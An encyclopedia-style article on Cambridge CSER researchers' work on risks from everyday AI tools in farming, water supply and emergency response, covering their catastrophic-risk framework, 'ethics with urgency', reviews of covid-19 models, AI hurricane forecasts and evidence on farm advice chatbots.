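# AI risks in farming, water supply and emergency response: the work of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

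## The Cambridge group and its idea of a critical system

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University studies how humanity might die out or civilisation collapse, and how to make either less likely. Since 2020 a few of its researchers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) need not be very advanced to do large-scale harm. They write about fairly ordinary tools, such as software that helps doctors decide whom to treat first, recommends when to spray a crop or controls a city's water pumps. Societies cannot do without hospitals, farms and waterworks. The group argues that if their operators adopt such tools quickly and with little testing, one fault or attack could hurt very many people at once.

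### The centres and the people

CSER dates from 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* names its founders as the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. CSER works closely with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which Cambridge set up in 2015–16 with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. CSER covers extreme risks of every kind, from volcanoes to engineered viruses, while CFI deals with AI. The two run a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, on how AI could have lasting or extreme effects on society and what governments and companies could do about them. In November 2023 the university put both centres and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI under a new Institute for Technology and Humanity.

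Asaf Tzachor is the first author of most of the papers. His field is sustainability, and he came to AI through his work on food. At CSER he led a project on food security and global catastrophic risks, according to *Dr Asaf Tzachor*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). He has also been head of strategy and sustainability at Israel's Ministry of Environmental Protection. He is now vice dean of the School of Sustainability at Reichman University in Israel, where he was acting dean from 2023 to 2025, and he still does research with CSER, according to his Reichman staff page, *Dr. Asaf Tzachor*.

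Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has a doctorate in genome evolution and has spent most of his career building institutions. He was CSER's founding executive director and returned as acting director from 2021 to 2023. According to CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, he now directs the joint programme with CFI and works mainly on the most capable AI models and on cooperation with researchers in China.

Shahar Avin, a former software engineer, wrote his doctoral thesis on how to allocate public money for research. The University of Cambridge lists him as a senior research associate at CSER and as co-lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a widely read report on how criminals and states might misuse AI.

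Jess Whittlestone, whose doctorate is in behavioural science, was deputy director of the joint programme before she left for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. She was its head of AI policy in 2023. A profile from GovAI, another AI policy institute, lists Hamish Hobbs as the think tank's Director of AI Policy, so Whittlestone has probably changed roles since.

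Whittlestone's views help to explain why a centre for existential risk studies irrigation software. People who worry about AI often divide into those concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with a future catastrophe. Whittlestone co-wrote a paper arguing that this division is unhelpful, according to a 2023 TIME profile of her. She granted that the two concerns sometimes compete, but thought that many of the remedies are the same, above all more oversight of technology companies. The papers on emergencies, farming and water fall between the two concerns. They cover software that people already use or could soon buy, and examine how far the damage could spread, as researchers on catastrophic risk usually do for pandemics and nuclear war.

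### The papers

Five publications make up the core of the work.

- "Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency" (2020) is a two-page Comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on the use of AI in emergencies.
- A 2021 article in the *BMJ*, the British medical journal, takes up the ethical use of AI against covid-19. Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh are among its authors.
- "Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities" (2022) is a six-page Perspective, also in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction.
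- "Rewards, risks and responsible deployment of artificial intelligence in water systems" (2023) appeared in *Nature Water*. Its first author is Catherine Richards, who has written several papers with Tzachor; he and Avin are co-authors.
- "Large language models and agricultural extension services" (2023), in *Nature Food*, includes a test of the farming advice that the chatbot ChatGPT gives. Extension services are the advisers whom governments and charities send to farmers.

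In the Nature journals, a Comment is a short opinion piece, and a Perspective is a longer argument about where a field stands or should go. Neither the 2020 Comment nor the 2022 Perspective reports an experiment. Both argue from examples, including past events and hypothetical ones their authors thought plausible. Such examples can show that a certain kind of failure is possible and how it would unfold, but not how often such failures occur or how large they tend to be. Of the five papers, only the *Nature Food* paper tested a working system, and it assessed the quality of some advice, not whether a food supply could collapse.

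### What it takes to make a global catastrophe

An earlier paper by Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and four colleagues explains how trouble in farming or water supply could endanger humanity as a whole. They presented it at CSER's 2016 conference and published it in the journal *Futures* in 2018. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024) reprint it in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* and remark that it has shaped much of CSER's research since.

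Avin and colleagues define a global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that could kill a significant portion of the human population and might also leave the survivors more vulnerable to later threats. Earlier researchers had mostly studied such events one at a time, tracing each from its cause to the deaths. Avin and colleagues instead look for the parts that different catastrophes share. They find three: a critical system pushed past its safe limits, a mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to prevent or contain either of these.

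Their main illustration is a very large asteroid heading for Earth. Nobody has the technology to deflect it, which is the failure of prevention. The impact throws up dust that drifts around the planet, which is the global spread mechanism. The dust blocks sunlight for so long that the world's food system, which is the critical system, breaks down in a way people cannot overcome. Removing any one of these three elements would change the outcome. A working deflection system would prevent the impact. If the dust settled within a few hundred kilometres, the disaster would be regional. If people could grow enough food without sunlight, many of them could live through the dark years.

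Avin and colleagues define a **critical system** as any system or process whose disturbance beyond a certain limit could sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They sort the systems covered by this deliberately broad definition into seven groups, from the physical and biogeochemical (such as the carbon and water cycles) through cells, organs and whole organisms to ecosystems and what they call sociotechnological systems. Each level depends on those below it. Food supply and health care are near the top. People's cells can keep working when these systems fail, but without them the Earth could not support its present population, and people would have much less to fall back on in a crisis. Avin and colleagues add that losing a critical system can do more harm than the original disturbance, for example through long cuts to water and electricity or the social unrest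 that follows a shock.

The second component, the **global spread mechanism**, is important to the argument because most failures of critical systems stay local. In the paper's farming example, a regional crop failure "would fall far short" of a global catastrophic risk. To threaten most of humanity, the damage has to reach far beyond one region. Winds and ocean currents can carry it, as can human networks such as air travel and the internet, and some events are large enough to affect the whole planet directly. Damage can also spread through replicators, or things that copy themselves, which in the paper include viruses, computer worms and even ideas. It spreads fastest when these mechanisms combine. In a pandemic, a germ multiplies and travels through a network of airports. A cyber attack could likewise use a self-copying worm to move through computer networks, shutting down health services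 and disrupting mines and power plants.

The third component is **prevention and mitigation failures**, which are human and can occur in one person's judgement, between people, inside an institution or between states. One example is the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had to promote it, staff moved between the regulator and the companies, and groupthink made matters worse. The paper acknowledges that Fukushima was a local disaster and not a global catastrophe, but the accident shows how an institution can fail to stop a known hazard that it exists to prevent. The paper also warns that the usual response to disasters, which is to recover, compensate and rebuild, is of no use where people have little time to react and no second chance.

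### Where AI comes into the framework

The paper includes a table of eight scenarios, showing which systems each would damage and how the damage would spread. The scenarios are an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption, a natural pandemic, the collapse of ecosystems, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, weaponised AI, and the sudden end of a geoengineering scheme that had been holding temperatures down. In their introduction the authors also mention accidents in advanced AI, and they class both AI possibilities among the more speculative ones. A program that schedules irrigation is neither a weapon nor the kind of advanced AI they had in mind, so the table does not directly support the later worry about everyday tools.

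The framework does leave room for that worry. Among the problems that deserve more attention, Avin and colleagues list how to make critical digital systems withstand disruption "by error or malice", and a bad update to software that thousands of farms rely on would be such an error. They say their eight scenarios are far from a complete list, and they propose using the classification to combine systems and spread mechanisms in ways nobody has yet examined, which might reveal dangers that researchers have overlooked. The papers on farming and water seem to explore one of these neglected areas, though seldom in those terms.

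AI risks in farming, water supply and emergency response are still neglected. Cremades (2026) summarised a new horizon scan, a structured survey of expert opinion about emerging problems, which ranks fifteen neglected or emerging contributors to global catastrophic risk. AI in nuclear weapons systems comes first and cascading failures of global food systems come third. Five of the entries centre on AI, but none of the fifteen is about the software that runs farms or waterworks.

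The framework has limitations that also affect the group's later work. It sorts risks but does not estimate their probabilities. Avin and colleagues note that a measure that helps against several catastrophes is not necessarily the most urgent, since likelihood, cost and effectiveness also matter. They leave the limit of each critical system to future research, on the model of the "planetary boundaries" that environmental scientists have proposed for the climate and the oceans. One can therefore call food supply a critical system without knowing how much of it the world could lose before the definition applies. They also leave the size of a global catastrophe open, referring only to a "significant portion" of humanity. Cremades suggests roughly a quarter, or else severe disruption of the systems everyone depends on.

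### Food before AI

The food system comes up often in this way of thinking. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars have different causes, but each could block sunlight and starve people, so Avin and colleagues suggest that ways to produce food through a winter of several years may deserve more attention than they get. Tzachor instead started with farms and asked what could make them fail.

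Tzachor set out his answer in 2019 in *Down the Hunger Spiral*, a guest essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The essay begins with how narrow the world's diet has become. Wheat, maize, rice and soybean take up roughly half of all cropland, and much of the world relies on a small number of exporting countries. Farmers and governments built this system to feed more people, and it did. But Tzachor argues that it also sets off four feedback loops, chains of cause and effect that end up damaging farming itself.

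The first involves the climate. A larger and richer population wants more food, especially meat and dairy. Farming and its supply chains produce about a third of human greenhouse gas emissions. As the planet warms, melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, thawing permafrost gives off methane, and burning forests release stored carbon. All of this adds to the warming, which harms crops.

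The second is about fish. Warmer and more acidic seas disturb marine life while fleets take too much of it. Tzachor reports that of 600 fish stocks that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization monitors, 58 percent could not support a larger catch and 31 percent were already overfished. Fish supply about 17 percent of the animal protein people eat worldwide, and as much as half in some poorer countries.

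In the third loop, failed harvests lead to migration, riots and war. Tzachor cites an estimate that the food crisis of 2007–08 helped set off unrest in 61 countries, with violent riots in 23. Instability then deters investment that would have helped farms cope with bad weather, so the next harvest is more likely to fail.

The fourth concerns pests, diseases and transport. Plant and livestock diseases spread more easily in a warmer climate, and storms cut food transport routes. In 2017 Hurricane Harvey disrupted the railways to the Texas Gulf ports and stopped grain exports from the region.

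None of the four involves AI. Like the later Comment and Perspective, the essay is an argument about mechanisms. Tzachor labels each of his diagrams a "dynamic hypothesis". Many of the single links have good evidence behind them, but he does not estimate how strong a whole loop is or how soon it might bring the system down, so the word "disintegration" is stronger than the essay supports. He also uses "catastrophe" more loosely than Avin and colleagues do. He writes that, with 821 million people undernourished, catastrophe is in many respects already here.

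In the essay, Tzachor sees technology as part of the solution. He wants governments to change the subsidies that reward the present system and to put a lot of money into new farming technology and new kinds of food. He has continued to make that case. Reichman University's list of his publications includes a 2022 paper, from the same year as his warning about AI in agriculture, on how digital twins (computer models that mirror a real farm or supply chain) could transform food production.

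## Using AI in an emergency: whether ethical review can keep pace

The earliest of the group's five papers came out in June 2020, a few months into the covid-19 pandemic. Hospitals were short of tests, beds and staff, and developers were offering software that could, for example, read lung scans or rank patients for treatment. In this Comment, Tzachor, Whittlestone, Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that ethical review should speed up in an emergency rather than be skipped. They called this approach **ethics with urgency**.

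### A faster kind of review

*Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19* (2021), a *BMJ* article by Cave, Whittlestone and colleagues, gives the reasoning at more length. If a tool might save many lives in an emergency, a government has good reason to introduce it quickly and everywhere. But speed leaves less time for testing, and scale multiplies the harm from any fault that the tests miss. Cave and colleagues want review to be "accelerated, but not abandoned". Otherwise, they warn, side effects could outweigh the benefits and the public could lose trust in the technology.

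CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), a summary of the Comment, gives three minimum elements of ethics with urgency. The first is rapid foresight, which means trying to work out what could go wrong. Second, developers need processes to ensure that a system behaves as intended. Third, independent ethical oversight should be continuous rather than a single approval before launch.

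In an interview for MIT Technology Review, Heaven's *If AI is going to help us in a crisis* (2020), Whittlestone wanted people with technical expertise involved at every level, because she worried that the officials and executives who decide how to use AI do not always understand how it can fail. She also wanted governments to be open about what they use a system for, which is separate from whether anyone can explain its algorithm. Cave and colleagues add that health authorities should decide before a crisis whom they will consult and how, so that the public can later hold them to it.

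The group also claims that none of this need cause delay. According to CSER, the three processes could bring the benefits of a new technology sooner, because they strengthen public trust in it. Whittlestone gave Heaven a second reason when she said that ethics takes less time if developers build it in from the start. She thought AI was never likely to play a huge part in the pandemic, but hospitals were testing a few systems for diagnosis and for allocating resources, and she said they might have used these more widely if the designers had done so. The two reasons need different evidence, because the first depends on how the public reacts to a tool and the second on how much work remains when the emergency arrives.

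### Four principles from medicine

Cave and colleagues would base ethical review on four principles that doctors already use: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They do not think anyone can apply these as a checklist.

Beneficence means doing good. Cave and colleagues say a promise to "save lives" is too vague, since it could justify almost anything, including facial recognition on every street. Officials should say who will benefit and how, then ask whether the benefit is worth the intrusion. If a contact-tracing app can work without a permanent record of everyone's movements, its makers should not keep one.

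Autonomy requires that people stay in control of their decisions. Doctors who receive a diagnosis from software need to know the assumptions behind it and how uncertain it is, or they may defer to it, a habit known as automation bias. Justice concerns who gains and who loses. For instance, researchers at MIT and Harvard built a model to detect covid-19 from coughs that people could record on a smartphone. In 2019 only about 41.5 percent of the world's population had a smartphone, so everyone else would be missing from the data and unable to use the service.

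Non-maleficence means avoiding harm. Cave and colleagues give the example of triage, the ranking of patients when there is not enough treatment for all. Some covid-19 models predicted only the risk of death, not the risk of long covid, whose symptoms can persist for months after an infection. Their designers had left long covid out of the objective function, the mathematical statement of what a model should optimise. This omission does little damage if the patients most likely to die are also the most likely to develop long covid, because the ranking would be much the same, but if the two risks do not go together, a hospital that relies on the model alone could increase the total harm.

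Suppose, for example, that a hospital has enough of a drug for 100 patients, and must choose between 100 older people and 100 younger ones. The drug would prevent one death in the older group, and no deaths but 20 cases of long covid in the younger group. A ranking by risk of death puts the older group first, which is the better choice only if one death is worse than 20 cases of long covid. Most people would probably think it is if the illness lasted a few weeks, but fewer would if it lasted for years. Doctors who follow the ranking may not realise that they have made this judgement.

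In its account of the *BMJ* work, the University of Cambridge describes a case at Stanford's medical centre. In December 2020 an algorithm there put people working from home ahead of staff on the covid wards for vaccination, and protests followed. Comparing a few names on the list with the ward rota would probably have exposed the mistake, so a useful check need not take long.

### The objections

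One objection to ethical review is that people die because of the delay. Cave and colleagues cite a September 2020 Telegraph story that reported Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, as saying the National Health Service (NHS) could save lives by giving data to technology giants. Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, suggest more cautiously that urgency could justify more flexible standards in some emergencies, though high stakes might call for stricter ones. A month of review would lead to about 300 more deaths if a tool would have saved ten lives a day, but whether the tool works is one of the things the reviewers are supposed to find out.

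Others doubt that the reviewers would have any power. Heaven told Whittlestone that proposals for ethics boards made him sigh because the boards tend to be toothless. She said she sighed too, and hoped the crisis would push people towards practical solutions. Green (2021), a researcher at the University of Michigan, calls technology ethics "vague and toothless" and says that companies absorb it into their own incentives. He also objects that it focuses narrowly on individual engineers and on design. That objection also applies to Whittlestone's remedy, which relies heavily on training engineers. After Google shut down its AI ethics council, Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute told MIT Technology Review that such boards need public accountability and real authority. CSER's summary of the Comment calls for independent oversight but does not mention any power to stop a deployment.

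Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf, who also wrote about technology and the pandemic, argue that machine learning itself creates social risk. In their view, a system can work exactly as its makers intended and still shift risk onto people who were already badly off. The University of Cambridge gives the example of US prisons, which managed the risk of covid-19 infection with an algorithm for predicting reoffending that researchers had shown to be racially biased. A technical check would not settle whether prisons should have used it at all.

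Much of the disagreement comes down to whether early review holds up useful tools or brings them into use sooner.

### What happened to the covid-19 models

The pandemic produced hundreds of models for diagnosing covid-19 or predicting its course. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed them in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, updating the review until 2022. They rated each model's risk of bias, which here means flaws in a study that probably make the model look more accurate than it is.

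Cave and colleagues cite an early version of this review and describe it as covering 145 diagnostic models, all at high risk of bias. The review did rate all 145 at high risk of bias, but only 91 were diagnostic. Another 50 predicted how patients would fare, and four identified people at risk in the general population. Wynants and colleagues advised against using any of the 145 in practice at that point.

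The final version is slightly more encouraging. It covers 606 prognostic models, counting each test of an existing model separately. Wynants and colleagues rated 545 of them, or 90 percent, at high risk of bias, 32 as unclear and 29 at low risk. In two-thirds of the 606 the developers used too few patients, and in more than half they evaluated the model's performance badly or incompletely. Even the studies at low risk of bias gave weaker results when researchers tried a model on new patients. The usual measure, the C index, is 1 for a model that separates patients perfectly and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in the low-risk studies that developed a model and from 0.56 to 0.78 in those that tested one elsewhere. Five models performed adequately. *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation*, a study of covid-19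 risk scores, could recommend only one for clinical use, the 4C Mortality Score. It suggests that more guidance during development would have made the scores work better across different groups of patients.

This is good evidence that people produced many unreliable tools in a hurry, but it does not show how much harm the tools did. Developers released about two in five of the new prognostic models in a form that doctors could use, such as a web calculator, but Wynants and colleagues did not measure how many doctors used them or what happened to the patients. Nor did they compare the models with others built outside an emergency, so haste may be only part of the reason the models were unreliable. Some of the models were simple point scores that few people would call AI. The review contains no measure of what the public thought, so it does not test the claim about trust.

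Wynants and colleagues dropped diagnostic models from their final update because ordinary covid-19 tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020. A reliable scan-reading program would have been far more useful in April than in October. It could have lost most of its value during a six-month review, even if the reviewers had approved it. This supports concerns about delay and is a reason to do as much of the review as possible before the emergency.

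### Contact-tracing apps and public trust

Contact-tracing apps, which warn people who have been near an infected person, are a more direct test of the trust claim, because they work only if many people install them. Cave and colleagues use them as their main example of why trust matters. They report that British public health officials first wanted to gather the data centrally, so that machine learning could help predict the spread of the disease. Legal and security experts preferred to keep it decentralised to protect privacy, and Britain eventually chose a decentralised app.

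Cave and colleagues do not say how many people installed the app, or whether a centralised one would have attracted fewer. Testing the claim would require comparing uptake between similar places that reviewed their apps differently. Even then, uptake is an imperfect measure of trust, because governments can pressure people into installing an app they dislike, and some people who would gladly use one have no smartphone. According to the University of Cambridge, up to 10 percent of people in some UK groups do not have one. The more modest claim that mishandling data creates suspicion has better support. After a controversy over the partnership between the AI company DeepMind and the Royal Free, a London NHS trust, privacy groups warned against plans to widen access to NHS data.

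### Emergency wards and humanitarian aid

Two recent reviews show that researchers have done little on the question since. Lim and colleagues found 33 papers on the ethics of AI in emergency and intensive care. Nineteen were mostly positive about the technology and none was negative overall. The papers covered familiar subjects such as bias, privacy and accountability, mostly superficially, and contained little about urgency or high stakes. Six years after the Comment, this literature still barely covered its central question. Lim and colleagues searched only academic databases, so hospitals may have procedures that they missed. Emergency wards also differ from a pandemic because, although a doctor there may have minutes to decide about a patient, the hospital can spend a year testing the software before buying it.

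Aid agencies often have less room for such care. *Ethical implications related to processing of personal data and artificial intelligence* (Kreutzer, Orbinski and colleagues, 2025) notes that donor governments provided $21.2 billion of the $49.6 billion needed for humanitarian aid in 2024. The shortfall makes cheap ways of assessing people's needs attractive. Kreutzer and colleagues reviewed 218 studies of how agencies handle the data of people in crises, including 66 that discussed AI. They sorted 22 ethical issues under the same four medical principles that Cave and colleagues use. Privacy came up most often, in 134 studies. Only four studies had an author from a low-income country.

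Kreutzer and colleagues say that agencies seldom hold back a new tool because of its risks. One exception was Oxfam, which in 2015 stopped using biometrics, such as fingerprints, while it assessed the dangers. About half of the studies draw on real examples, so the concerns are not merely theoretical. But neither review compares tools that went through early ethical review with tools that did not, so they neither support nor weaken the claim about trust.

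### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have had more success bringing AI into emergency work. They began using AI models in operations in June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). DeepMind reported in *Nature* in August 2026 that its model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

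The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* reports that the National Hurricane Center and its partners tested the AI tools before anyone used them for operational decisions. Forecasters then began using them in the 2025 season, alongside the older models that calculate the weather from the laws of physics. Hogsett says that 2024 and 2025 were largely about "building trust in the new tools". In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the blended forecasts that its staff consult.

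Hurricanes suit this kind of testing because forecasts can be checked within days. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* reports that, by the center's own scores for the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model slightly beat the official forecasts of storms' paths from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In figures up to 6 September 2026, given in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026), the model beat the official path forecasts by as much as 30 percent at five days and was about level with them on storm strength.

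The scores also reveal faults. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths well in 2025, but it predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple historical average would have. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. Lowry still advises caution because the correction does not yet cover the sets of forecasts that professionals rely on most. This is close to what the Comment means by continuing oversight.

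Supporters of faster deployment could also argue that if the model is better than the official forecast five days ahead, caution may reduce accuracy. Lowry answers that the center deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency, since officials cannot keep ordering and cancelling evacuations as a model's forecast changes every six hours. Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, and that specialists have to judge which to believe.

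Hogsett describes trust among professional forecasters, so the hurricane case does not show that review wins over the public. It does support Whittlestone's second reason, that work done beforehand saves time later, because the forecasters had finished most of their testing before the storms of 2026 formed. They also had decades of records, new storms every year and older models to fall back on, whereas doctors facing a new virus start with hardly any data. Developers preparing for rarer emergencies have to create their own chances to practise, which is part of the appeal of the digital sandboxes, or supervised trial sites, that Tzachor and his colleagues later proposed for farming.

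## AI in farming and water supply: the risks described and the evidence

Farmers already use AI to diagnose plant diseases, predict yields and decide when to irrigate. In their 2022 Perspective, Tzachor, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two agricultural researchers, Medha Devare and Brian King, expected such tools to spread quickly and to do a lot of good. They also warned that developers may train the tools on poor data, design them to maximise yield and ignore everything else, or supply the same system to so many farms that one fault harms them all.

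### Poor data and poor advice

For decades agricultural researchers have concentrated on staples such as wheat, rice and maize. They have collected much less data on cassava, sorghum and quinoa, which matter more to many of the poorest farmers, and little on mixed systems such as grazing animals among trees. Much of the existing data is hard to find or in incompatible formats. Tzachor and his co-authors feared that decision support systems, software that advises farmers, would therefore serve some farmers badly, that those farmers would stop trusting digital advice, and that food security would eventually suffer.

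Some of the same researchers tried this out in a quick experiment on a chatbot that is now three years old. In *Large language models and agricultural extension services*, Tzachor, Devare and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for technical advice for Nigerian cassava farmers. Koo, Devare and King, three of the paper's eight authors, describe the result in a blog post, *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* On weed control, some answers left out what to do at each stage of the crop's growth, and others recommended products that smallholders might not be able to afford. The three called the answers "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly helpful".

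Human advisers make mistakes too. In *Evaluating responses by ChatGPT to farmers' questions on irrigated lowland rice cultivation*, Ibrahim, Senthilkumar and Saito (2024) put 32 questions from Nigerian rice farmers to ChatGPT and to six local extension agents. Four evaluators scored the answers and generally preferred ChatGPT's. Like the cassava result, this fits the claim about data, because rice is one of the best-documented crops in the world.

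Digital Green, a non-profit whose chatbot has handled over 1.5 million queries in four countries, has measured how much a general-purpose model leaves out when it answers farmers' questions. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) split experts' answers to farmers in Bihar, India, into single facts, such as a dose of urea and the day to apply it, and counted how many of them a model's answers included. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, included 26.2 percent of the facts, and 50.3 percent after extra training on facts that experts had checked.

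That figure is the model's recall. Precision is the share of the model's own statements that match the experts' facts, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. F1 rose less, from 37.2 to 51.8 percent. Calculated roughly from these averages, precision seems to have fallen from about 64 to about 53 percent. A statement that matches nothing on the experts' list may still be true, but the training may have made the answers fuller without making each statement more reliable.

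*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) covers five AI advice services in Kenya and Bihar. Agronomists rated several models' answers very highly and found no significant differences between the models. Singh and colleagues' results were less favourable, but they counted missing facts, while the agronomists judged whole answers, and a correct answer can still leave out half of what a farmer needs.

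Most of the five services translate a farmer's question into English before answering it, which causes some errors. Translation software sometimes mistranslated the Hindi word for paddy as "money", and once turned a question about mushrooms into one about mosquitoes.

The predicted loss of trust among farmers does not seem to have happened. In a survey of over 800 users, the services had an average net promoter score (the share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics) of 60, compared with 46 for digital farm services worldwide. However, the sample was unusually well educated, with 30 percent holding a degree or similar qualification.

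A recent case in China suggests that trusting AI too much can be as dangerous as trusting it too little. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* describes how a 67-year-old farmer named Wu lost his sesame crop in 2026 after following a chatbot's advice. According to 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), Wu doubted the app at first, but after a year of mostly good answers he did whatever it recommended. In July it gave him a complete spraying plan that included fomesafen, a weedkiller for soybean fields, and about 10 hectares of his seedlings died overnight.

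The chat had a small-print warning at the top telling users to check the answers, but Wu had never noticed it. Local pesticide dealers told the reporter that nobody should spray fomesafen on sesame, so Wu would have saved the crop by asking at a shop. A year of good advice had encouraged Wu to trust the answers without checking them, which is the automation bias that Cave and colleagues feared in doctors.

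### When yield is the only goal

Earlier farming technology raised yields but also polluted water, eroded soil and reduced the variety of crops. Tzachor and his co-authors expected AI to have the same effects if developers reward a model only for yield. In an example from the University of Cambridge, such a model overuses fertiliser because it is not penalised for damaging soil and rivers.

A field trial in the United States came close to testing this. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, 2026) describes how researchers entered ChatGPT-4o in a farm management competition against experienced farmers with similar plots. It made decisions for the whole season using data on soil, weather and past performance, and the researchers occasionally adjusted them. Its yield was in the top third and significantly higher than the farmers' average. But its plot used irrigation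 water less efficiently than average and was not among the most profitable.

This roughly matches the pattern the Perspective predicts, though the evidence comes from only one plot. The result may also simply reflect missing data. The researchers noted that the model struggled when it lacked data such as the cost of irrigation, and without that cost it had little basis for economising on water.

Other farm AI reduces chemical use. John Deere's See & Spray uses cameras to find weeds and sprays only those, which cuts herbicide use by 58 percent, according to a study cited in the agricultural economics magazine Choices. Manufacturers can sell such machines because farmers save money by using less herbicide. Farmers have less reason to prevent nitrogen from washing into a river, since it mostly harms other people. Narrow optimisation is therefore most worrying where the harm falls outside the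 farm, because neither the farmer nor the software company has much reason to measure it.

More than 98 million children work in farming, fishing and forestry. An AI program that recommends more weeding, without data on who does the weeding, could add to their work.

Tzachor and his co-authors also worried that smallholders would be left out. Smallholders work about 475 million of the world's 570 million farms, often without a good internet connection. Richer farms might benefit first, and smallholders who did adopt AI might become tied to a company's system they do not fully understand. Language and a lack of digital skills are further obstacles, though the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* argues that chatbots can help by talking with farmers in their own languages.

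Some of the services in Kenya and Bihar also work over an ordinary telephone line. Women gave the five services higher scores than men did. But a third of the surveyed farmers did not find the information easy to understand, and half of those who had not acted on it said they lacked the money or could not get the supplies.

### How one fault could reach many farms

The Perspective's main example of an accident at scale is a hypothetical case in which thousands of farms grow the same variety of wheat and leave irrigation, fertilising and inspection to the same algorithms. If the model contains an error or badly calibrated sensors understate the nitrogen in the soil, the system applies too much fertiliser. The excess harms the microbes that keep the soil fertile, and yields fall across a whole region. Monoculture makes the damage worse because plants of a single variety are likely to react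 to the mistake in the same way everywhere.

A faulty sensor affects only the farm where it is installed, unless the manufacturer has miscalibrated a whole batch, but a faulty model could affect every customer. Even then, somebody has to buy and deliver the extra fertiliser, and soil usually deteriorates over several seasons, so farmers would have many chances to notice. Tzachor and his co-authors do not estimate how much excess fertiliser, over how large an area, would cause widespread crop failure. A mistake with pesticides seems more dangerous because, as Wu discovered, it can destroy a crop before anyone has time to react.

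The Perspective's argument is also weak on the component that farms are supposed to share. It warns that TensorFlow and PyTorch could become central points of failure. Both are software libraries, ready-made code that developers use to build and run models, and they do not manage farms. Each company can keep its own copy, choose when to update it and train its own model, so an ordinary bug would appear at different times and in different ways, and often not at all.

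A vendor's cloud service is more likely than a software library to cause a common-mode failure, in which many units fail together because they share one faulty component. The vendor typically runs one live system for all its customers, so a bad update can reach every farm on the same day, and if the servers go down, they all lose service at once. A library could still cause such a failure if an attacker slipped malicious code into a version that many companies install, or if a bug distorted the same calculation in all their products without anyone noticing.

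Farm advice services already share components of this sort. Two of the five services that Collis and colleagues describe use the same technology company, Gooey.ai, which reused part of its work on one for the other. This saved a lot of time, but a fault in the shared code could now affect both. Collis and colleagues also want all such services to draw on the same checked agricultural information. This would probably improve the average answer, but any mistake in the information would affect more services.

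The Perspective also mentions "flash crashes", in which automated systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. These seem more likely in automated food trading than on farms, where most processes take days.

Tzachor and his co-authors gave two examples of deliberate attacks, both from 2021. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment, hit JBS, the world's largest meat processor, and NEW Cooperative, which supplies feed grain for 11 million farm animals in the United States. JBS had its plants running again within days. In June 2025 another cyberattack disrupted deliveries from United Natural Foods, a large American grocery distributor, and left some shops short of goods.

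None of these attacks depended on farm AI. They show that food companies are attractive targets and that a few of them handle a great deal of food. AI would give attackers more targets. Someone who broke into a vendor's servers might stop sprayers and harvesters in the few weeks when farmers need them most. The University of Cambridge also mentions poisoned datasets, where an attacker alters the data a model learns from. This could be harder to deal with than ransomware, because farmers might not notice it, whereas ransomware locks their screens.

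### The case for adopting AI quickly

Supporters of fast adoption point out that most farmers now get little advice. India has less than one extension agent for every 750 farmers, and Kenya has about one for every 1,000. If a chatbot is the only adviser available, it may be wrong to judge it against a good agronomist.

The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers an AI forecast of the start of the 2025 monsoon, up to four weeks ahead. The rains arrived early in the south and then stalled for almost three weeks. The forecast had predicted the pause, so farmers who read it could delay planting or choose another crop.

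Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks such forecasts probably bring farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. He helps run the project and gave this figure before his colleagues had surveyed how farmers used the messages. An earlier experiment in the Indian state of Telangana supports the general idea that forecasts help farmers. Farmers who received a monsoon forecast a month ahead adjusted their spending on planting, and the University of Chicago reports substantial savings and avoided losses.

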